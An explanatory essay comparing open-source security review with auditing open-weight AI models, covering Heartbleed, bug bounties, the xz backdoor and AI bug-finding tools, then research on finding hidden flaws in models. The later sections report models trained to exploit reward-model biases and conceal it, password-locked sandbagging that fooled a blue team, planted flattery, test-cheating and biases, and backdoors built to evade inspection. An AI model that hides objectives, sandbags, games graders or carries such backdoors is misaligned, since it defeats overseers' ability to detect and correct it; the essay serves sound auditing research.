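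The same problem affects the trend in the average age of fixed vulnerabilities, which has been rising. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* attributes the rise partly to the code itself getting older. A rising average would be good news in a project that introduces few new flaws and is working through its old ones. The researchers also found that vulnerable code survives for less time than other code, and that the difference is growing in some projects, which they suggest could be a sign of maturity. So people do find and remove vulnerabilities in public code, but it often takes them years.

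### Would closed software have been safer?

None of this counts against openness unless closed software does better, and the two are hard to compare. Ozment and Schechter could date vulnerabilities because OpenBSD publishes every change to its code, but outsiders usually can't do this for a closed program.

Ozment and Schechter report that Rescorla found no convincing decline in vulnerability reports for two closed-source systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, or for the open-source FreeBSD 4.0. He did find a decline for Red Hat Linux 6.2, which was also open source, but other factors may explain it. Four systems with unreliable dates are not enough to show whether open or closed code is more secure, but they give no sign of a large advantage for either.

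In a 2006 blog post, Microsoft argued that Raymond's reasoning applies to any software with enough testers and developers. The post compares an imaginary open-source project with five core developers and 20 users who help with the code to a closed one with 50 developers and 50 testers. If each has 500 active users, there is little reason to expect the open project to find and fix more bugs. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this argument, but the example is fair. The company could also point to more than a million people who had tried a major update to Windows XP before its release. Those users could report crashes without seeing any source code, but they would have been much less likely to find a flaw like Heartbleed, which didn't cause crashes in normal use.

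People have also long disagreed about how much public code helps attackers, who can read it as easily as anyone else. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2002 that under fairly ordinary assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a pattern in testing large systems, which have a huge number of bugs that vary greatly in how hard they are to find. Testers find fewer bugs per hour as testing goes on. After t hours of testing and fixing, they find roughly K/t bugs per hour, where K is a constant that depends on the system.

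Suppose that hiding the source code makes everyone's search ten times slower. The defenders' t hours then accomplish only as much as t/10 hours with the source, so more bugs remain, and a searcher who could see the code would find them at a rate of 10K/t. But an attacker can't see the code either and works at a tenth of that speed, so the attacker finds bugs at a rate of K/t, the same rate as if the source were open.

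Anderson's point was to direct attention to whatever upsets this balance, and several things can:

- **Who does the defending.** A closed-software company's own staff can read its code. If they do nearly all the defensive work, secrecy slows attackers and costs the defence little. If outsiders would have done most of it, secrecy loses more than it gains. Skilled attackers can also learn a lot by taking apart the version that computers run, so secrecy may hinder them less than it hinders a volunteer.
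- **When the code becomes public.** If a company publishes code that it has only tested slowly from the outside, attackers can immediately find bugs at the higher rate of 10K/t. The balance returns only after defenders have caught up.
- **How quickly fixes reach users.** Open-source projects often put a security fix in their public code weeks or months before announcing it, which gives attackers who watch the code a head start. A closed-software company avoids that problem, but it may also put off a fix if customers can't see the flaw.
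- **How similar the searchers are.** A bug that defenders tend to miss may be easy for an attacker who uses a different method. Opening the code does more for defenders if it brings in people who search differently from the original team.

Anderson's calculation also assumes that defenders spend the same t hours whether the source is open or closed. Raymond hoped that openness would greatly increase those hours by attracting people no company would have hired. Linux attracted such people, but OpenSSL mostly did not before Heartbleed.

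### Code that can be read and code that is read

Suppose 10,000 programmers use an open-source library. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carefully reading a particular file, and anyone who does has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw in it. On average, one of them will read the file. If they all work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 26%. Three equally able people hired to read the file independently would have a 66% chance of finding it.

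If the library gains another 10,000 users who are just as likely to read the file, the chance of finding the flaw rises to about 45%. But users may be less likely to check a popular library because they assume someone else already has. If that halves each user's chance of reading the file, the expected number of readers stays at one and the chance of finding the flaw stays at 26%, even though the library has twice as many users.

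Readers tend to choose code that interests them, that they have the skills to review, or that an employer wants checked, so dull code that other programs rely on can easily go unread. A project can change this by asking particular people to read particular files. This is an ordinary part of running a review, but publishing the code doesn't make it happen.

Openness more clearly helps credibility. A sceptical customer can inspect an open-source project's code or pay someone else to do it, without the project's permission, and can publish the results, whereas the developer of a closed program can refuse to show its code. Lying about what the code does is therefore riskier for an open-source project, even when few people are reading it.

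Opening source code to many readers does much less to support the claim that a program has no serious vulnerabilities. Readers who find nothing rarely say so publicly, so a library that ten experts have studied can have the same public record as one that nobody has opened. Before April 2014, a user of OpenSSL had no easy way to tell whether experts had studied its code. That user would have learned far more from a signed report listing the reviewers, the version and files they read, and the time they spent than from the number of websites running the code.

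## What did paid experts and AI tools find in code that anyone could already read?

OpenSSL's code had been public since 1998, but developers suddenly found many flaws in it after Heartbleed, mainly because people now had the time and money to look. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund open-source projects that the internet depends on. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

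Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, followed OpenSSL until the end of 2019:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016, 86 were in public code written before Heartbleed, where any reader could have found them.

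The rate after 2016 is close to the rate of 7.0 a year in the four years just before Heartbleed, so the count is again a poor guide to security. The fall in severity is better evidence of improvement, because OpenSSL's developers were still testing and scanning the code.

The audits found relatively little. The first, in 2016, reported several potential bugs, including two that might have let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. However, OpenSSL credits the audit team with finding only one published vulnerability. A second team found two flaws in version 1.1.1, which the developers fixed before its release. Much of the improvement probably came from ordinary maintenance. The developers removed about 11% of the code, made the rest easier to read, and required a core team member to approve every change.

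They also made better use of automated tools. Coverity, a service that scans code for likely mistakes, first examined OpenSSL in 2006. In their notes on code changes, the developers stopped mentioning it in January 2009 and started again in May 2014, a month after Heartbleed, which suggests that free scanning is of little use to a project with nobody to act on the results.

We can't attribute all of the improvement to the new funding, because Walden studied only one project and had no similar project without new funding to compare it with. Heartbleed also brought publicity. The number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 before it to 554 afterwards, although most of the newcomers made only one change.

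### Paying for each flaw

Organisations that don't know who will find their flaws can pay for results. In a bug bounty, anyone can look for vulnerabilities, and the organisation pays for valid reports. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for two browsers:

| Browser | Total cost | Rewards paid | Cost per reward | Share of patched vulnerabilities |
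|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 | 28% |
| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

The Chrome and Firefox bounty programs each cost about $190,000 a year. According to the trade publication Network Computing, the researchers assumed that a browser security developer earns $100,000 and costs another 50% in overheads. To match the programs' cost per vulnerability, such a developer would have had to find about 130 vulnerabilities a year in Chrome or 50 in Firefox. But roughly three quarters of the patched vulnerabilities came from outside the programs, so the programs supplemented other security work.

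The cost per flaw also leaves out how much each discovery mattered. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that a report is worth more if an attacker would probably have found the flaw before the company's own staff did. The paper uses the likelihood that other people will rediscover a flaw to estimate how hard it is to find. By that measure, a flaw that several people report separately is urgent, even though the later reports give the company no new information.

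### Why newcomers help more than longer searches

Most people who earned a Chrome or Firefox reward earned only one. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found a similar limit in 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. As someone found more bugs in one programme, the rewards grew, but the chance of finding another fell faster. The expected payoff was roughly proportional to k^−0.45, where k is the number of bugs the person had found, so at the tenth bug it was about 35% of its value at the first. People who moved between programmes avoided this decline.

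The explanation is close to Raymond's point that different people find different bugs easy. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and any one researcher can see a random ten of them. Each month, a researcher finds half of the flaws they can see but haven't yet found. One researcher working for a year will find almost all of those ten and none of the other 90. Twelve researchers working for a month each will find about 46 different flaws in the same total time.

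This advantage disappears if all twelve have the same blind spots. It also shrinks if newcomers need most of their month to learn the code.

Maillart and colleagues recommend that bug bounty programmes recruit new researchers rather than try harder to keep the best existing ones. They found that programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. That figure is weaker evidence for recruiting than it looks, because the data come from rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably don't appear, and because a large programme with many bugs will also attract more people. On average, discoveries slowed after a programme's launch, partly because researchers left for newer programmes.

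### The xz backdoor

A stranger can help a project a lot by reporting a flaw, at little risk, but giving a stranger control of the code is much riskier, as the xz Utils case showed in 2024.

Almost every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of free programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. During 2022, several people with little history in the project complained on its mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions.

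In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that gives someone secret access. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular key take control through SSH, a standard program for logging in remotely. Many investigators suspect that the people who complained to Collin were part of the same operation.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while testing the speed of a database. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to xz and disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then, it had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

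Open code helped once someone was suspicious. Freund had no role in xz and didn't need permission to examine it or publish what he found. An outsider who noticed the same delay in a closed program could have complained to the company, but would have had much more trouble finding the cause.

But nobody caught the backdoor by reading the code, and Freund might not have noticed it if it had run faster. Part of it appeared only in the packaged releases, so even a careful reader of the public repository would not have seen all of it. Because the project was open, the attacker could also earn an overworked volunteer's trust through about two years of good work. A company can hire a malicious employee too, but it usually knows that person's identity.

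### AI tools and very old flaws

AI tools can read large amounts of dull code that volunteers avoid. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of what the model found. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it couldn't appear in their data because nobody had reported it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. Such tests reveal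 a flaw only if they happen to supply an input that makes the program fail, while someone reading the code may be able to work out what that input is. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic chose these examples and has a commercial interest in them, but the projects' maintainers have fixed all of the flaws.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is more than the 190 rewards the Firefox bounty paid in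 the three years Finifter and colleagues studied, although the browser had changed a great deal since then.

The model found much less in curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. About 1,465 people have contributed to curl's code, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools, which led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan 178,000 lines of the code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

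Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, included these results in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he thinks modern AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older code scanners. Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had already found many of the easier bugs, so the small number doesn't show that Mythos was worse than those tools.

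The Mythos result also doesn't show that curl had few vulnerabilities left. In late May, the project expected its vulnerability total for the year to reach 30, including flaws it had confirmed but not yet announced. By November the total was 81, according to Stenberg's later post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se. People found about 50 more in the six months after a scan that found one. Some of these may have been in new code, but a user who took the Mythos result to mean that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities would have been badly misled.

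Different AI tools sometimes find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, mentions an OpenSSL vulnerability that the AI security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker with a similar tool might have found it too.

### How many of the reports are right?

By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

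In a VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten findings were real. Anthropic's public ledger then contained 2,736 findings, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates. The withdrawn findings were 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's figure would predict, but more than half of the findings with a final outcome. Withdrawing a mistaken report usually takes less time than fixing a real flaw, so the eventual share of withdrawals will probably fall between those two figures.

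Claude's severity ratings are more clearly inflated. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

A later scan of curl looks very accurate or very inaccurate depending on whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong in a way that mattered, since following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. In total, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure.

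Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's findings. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic has partly addressed the problem by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A match can show that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash and didn't change it afterwards. It doesn't show that the finding was correct, which the software's maintainers are usually best placed to judge.

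### More reports than maintainers can handle

Maintainers also have to fix the flaws, and they have fallen far behind. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, an email in which Coopersmith (2026) quotes the company's counts. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
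|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported findings by May and 12% by November. Some of the others may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 without the outside firms' review. The company also thinks it misses some unannounced patches. But it acknowledges a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and says some maintainers have asked it to report them more slowly. Mozilla could fix 271 vulnerabilities in one release partly because it employs people to work on Firefox.

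At first, curl's problem was worthless reports. The project had offered a bounty since 2019, and people increasingly used AI to write plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. In one sixteen-hour period in January 2026, curl received seven reports. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026). The project ended its bounty that month to discourage bad reports, he explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se.

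From about March, the reports became much better. Stenberg says that invented flaws have almost disappeared, probably because the AI tools improved, though removing the reward may also have helped. But good reports take more work, because a maintainer may have to confirm each flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg, who was already used to working 50 hours a week, said he might have to cut his hours. He also admitted he was jealous of projects that had received money for full-time staff because of disastrous bugs.

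In October 2026, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so curl still handles the most serious vulnerabilities in private.

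## Can outsiders inspect a model's weights as they inspect source code?

Source code contains names, comments and instructions that a programmer wrote for a reason, and a careful reader can often work out what a program will do with an input that nobody has tried. Once someone had pointed out the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, any competent programmer could see what was wrong, and the developers fixed it by adding the missing length check. A model's weights have no equivalent of that faulty line. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers used in several experiments on this question, consists of about 70 billion numbers, and nobody chose any of them for a purpose.

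A reviewer mostly has to run a model and see what it does, or draw inferences from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, a reviewer who runs the model needs about 3,000 such conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. If it misbehaves only after a phrase that no reviewer thinks of typing, more samples won't help.

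A developer fixes a model by training it further on examples of better behaviour, because it can't correct a line as it would in source code. It then tests the model again, since the new training may have changed other behaviour too. Training can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted behaviours in a set of models and then trained the models not to admit to them. The models admitted to the behaviours far less often but still showed them.

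### What a reviewer can do with the weights

A reviewer who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer and control exactly what text goes into it. A chat service normally puts each message into a fixed format that marks which words are the user's and which are the model's. With the weights, the reviewer can drop that format and write the first few words of the model's reply, have the model continue raw text, or have it produce the user's side of a conversation. These tests don't involve looking inside the model, but they require more access than a chat window gives.

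A reviewer who has the weights can also train the model further. The reviewer gives the model one or more correct solutions to a task and adjusts the weights to make such solutions more likely. If the model's score then rises by much more than so few examples could teach, it probably had the ability already.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one for deception, a reviewer tells the model to play an honest or a dishonest character, has it process true and false statements, and fits a classifier that separates the activations produced under the honest character from those produced under the dishonest one. The reviewer then applies the classifier to activations from a real test. It may detect deception or something else that happened to differ between the two sets.

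Interpretability tools are meant to turn activations into something a person can understand. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. A reviewer can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, such as the average difference between its activations for honest and dishonest replies, and observing how the output changes.

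Natural language autoencoders are a newer tool in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used them while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. Outsiders could not have found this by reading transcripts. However, the autoencoders are trained to produce descriptions that make the activation easy to reconstruct, and those descriptions may be false.

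Reviewers can occasionally find a flaw in a model's weights without running the model. People often share small sets of add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, that change how a public model behaves. Some contain backdoors, which make the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and trained a classifier to identify the backdoored ones. It made no errors on new adapters for three small models. But the researchers had two advantages that a reviewer of a complete frontier model usually lacks. An adapter contains only the change made to a model, and they had labelled examples of backdoored adapters to train the classifier on.

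### The hidden-objective experiment

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well these methods work. One group plants a fault in a model, and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The first group knows the right answer, which nobody does for a real model.

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a separate model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, so some features of an answer raise its score more than they should. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so.

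*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built an open replica of this model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then used pairs of better and worse answers to train it not to disclose that behaviour. The resulting model had dozens of separate habits that all served one hidden aim.

Four human teams examined the original model, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This is encouraging because it shows that people can uncover an aim that a model's training was designed to hide. But four teams are far too few to show how many reviewers a frontier model needs. At least three of the four would succeed about 18% of the time even if each team had only a 40% chance of success, and at least one would fail about 19% of the time even if each had a 95% chance.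 A 95% chance that at least one team finds the objective would require six independent teams at the 40% success rate, but only one at the 95% rate.

Even with a hundred teams, the game would have measured only how hard this one objective was to find. It also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

People can play a game only once before they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same model to an AI agent equipped with interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%, about the same as the 43% chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. A larger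 number of independent agents would be expected to do better than that. The shortfall may come partly from shared blind spots and partly from the difficulty of picking out the right answer when only a few agents have found it.

Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies of one base model, trained each copy to have a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. A reviewer can attach this "introspection adapter" to any other model built from the same base. When they questioned the replica with the adapter attached, it described 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without the adapter. It never described the objective behind them. A developer who saw only the list of habits might train them away one at a time and leave the objective in place.

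### A game about hiding ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The game tested whether reviewers can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities could be released with too few safeguards.

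A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was a small change in the formatting of the instructions for using tools. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

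In the first phase, the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours, but could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them. At the end of each phase it gave a probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
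| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its percentages are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and no more than 50% for a harmless model. The verdicts would have been poor even without those thresholds.

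Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same sort of mistakes as a genuinely weak model. With Yew, the blue team had the opposite problem, because they expected a more capable model and so ordinary incompetence looked deliberate. The red team had taken Llama 3.1 8B and added layers that did nothing, so that it would look like a larger model. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference but still found the copy suspicious, for instance because it repeated commands that had already failed.

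The blue team relied most heavily on prompting. It tried various instructions, expecting the right one to improve a sandbagging model much more than a harmless one. But harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to instructions unrelated to the task.

Deception probes did better, giving clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. It had some reason for doubt, since the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had made a habit of Baobab and Oak because it expected this reaction.

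In the second phase, the blue team trained models on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly changed its mind about it. The team ran out of time before training Yew or training any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried this training on the hacking challenges after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed its hidden ability. But Baobab, which was not hiding any ability, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it.

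Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, which is enough for some purposes. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model can hack into a network can train it on one worked example, measure its score again and use the higher figure, without deciding whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this, but caution that a model locked by a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason. The example also has to come from the task being tested. Training Oak on other tasks did not reveal its hacking ability, and training the models not to refuse requests revealed no hidden ability in either sandbagger.

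The researchers declined to calculate detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. In the practice round, with simpler models and 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Much of the difference between the rounds came from how hard the red team tried.

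Shenoy and colleagues later used an introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak. About 33% of the responses described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. None described what the two models actually did. This result would be a reason to look more closely at a model, but it is far from enough to conclude that the model is sandbagging.

### Success rates across 56 models

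Sheshadri and colleagues designed *AuditBench* to produce the rates that these games could not. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These range from the obvious, such as constant flattery, to the subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

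| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus control over how replies begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model wrote a wide variety of inputs and returned all the results to the investigator. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator hardly used them. The investigator never asked the model it was investigating to continue raw text in two thirds of the attempts where it could have.

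Tools that look inside the model helped only with the easiest cases. In these, the researchers had planted a behaviour by training the model on documents that described it, and had used the weaker of two methods to train the model not to admit it. Five such tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger method, they lowered it by three or four points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

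More information can make an investigation worse. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder correctly found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator saw them and kept asking general questions about code. Tools that read a model's internals did help to reveal one model's bias against AI regulation. The investigator spotted it in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, although two of the methods that only vary the input text reached 15.

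These results don't show that access to weights is of little use. *AuditBench* did not test further training, which was the most useful method in the sandbagging game. Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% on the same models with their introspection adapter, which a reviewer can't attach without the weights. They reported 53% for the best earlier tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for it, so the adapter's lead could be anywhere from one to six percentage points. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the interpretability tools.

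There is reason to doubt that any of these rates would hold for a real frontier model. The planted behaviours came from a short burst of narrow training, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on those that arise naturally. High success rates in testing from the outside may also mean that the test models revealed their planted bias. In the experiments in *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor without interpretability tools did well on much the same models that openly mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is also a generous standard, since a developer would soon ignore a reviewer who sent it ten accusations, nine of them false.

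### Backdoors that no one can feasibly find

Better tools might raise all of these rates, but no practical inspection could find certain backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model is accurate on every test the bank runs, but the company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and it could sell that service to applicants.

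One such backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the component replaces the model's answer with whatever the company wants. A tester without the key could try inputs for centuries without triggering the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does.

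Someone with the weights still couldn't find an input that triggers this backdoor, but might notice that the model contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction hides even from a reviewer who has the weights and the training data. It works on a simple kind of network that decides yes or no according to the sign of

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here x is the input. The trainer draws the g's and b's at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the w's from data. A dishonest trainer instead draws the g's and b's from a distribution with a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so the decision flips.

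A dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor while using exactly the data and procedure the client asked for, by tampering only with the random numbers the procedure uses. To detect the backdoor, a reviewer would have to tell the doctored random numbers from genuine ones, which is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently.

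The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from reviewers who have the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer. Training a frontier model adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training. They describe the result as a proof of concept. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, and is no reason to think that accidental flaws are impossible to find.

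Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a more common kind of attack can't be hidden in the same way. In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips examples into the training data that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples can use the same training procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't install a trigger that is too complicated for this defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

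But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which the weights don't include. Testers might find some by chance, or an investigation might find them after an attack. The attacker can also avoid this limit by writing the backdoor directly into the weights instead of teaching it through data.

### What published weights leave out

An open-weight release is more like the finished program a closed-software company ships than like open source code. It usually leaves out the training data, the training code, and records of how the developer has used the model internally.

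A reviewer might learn from training data why a model behaves as it does, or which subjects to test, but the data would not always expose a deliberate attack. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests that were encrypted, for example with a substitution cipher. All the training data was either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading it might have seen nothing wrong. The introspection adapter revealed in 58% of attempts that the models would comply with harmful requests, but its output never mentioned the ciphers.

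Inspecting the weights can't find some backdoors, so the training code and the random numbers it used also matter. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove cryptographically that it had followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. This would take far more computation than the training itself, and it assumes that the client knows the right procedure, which only the developer knows for a frontier model.

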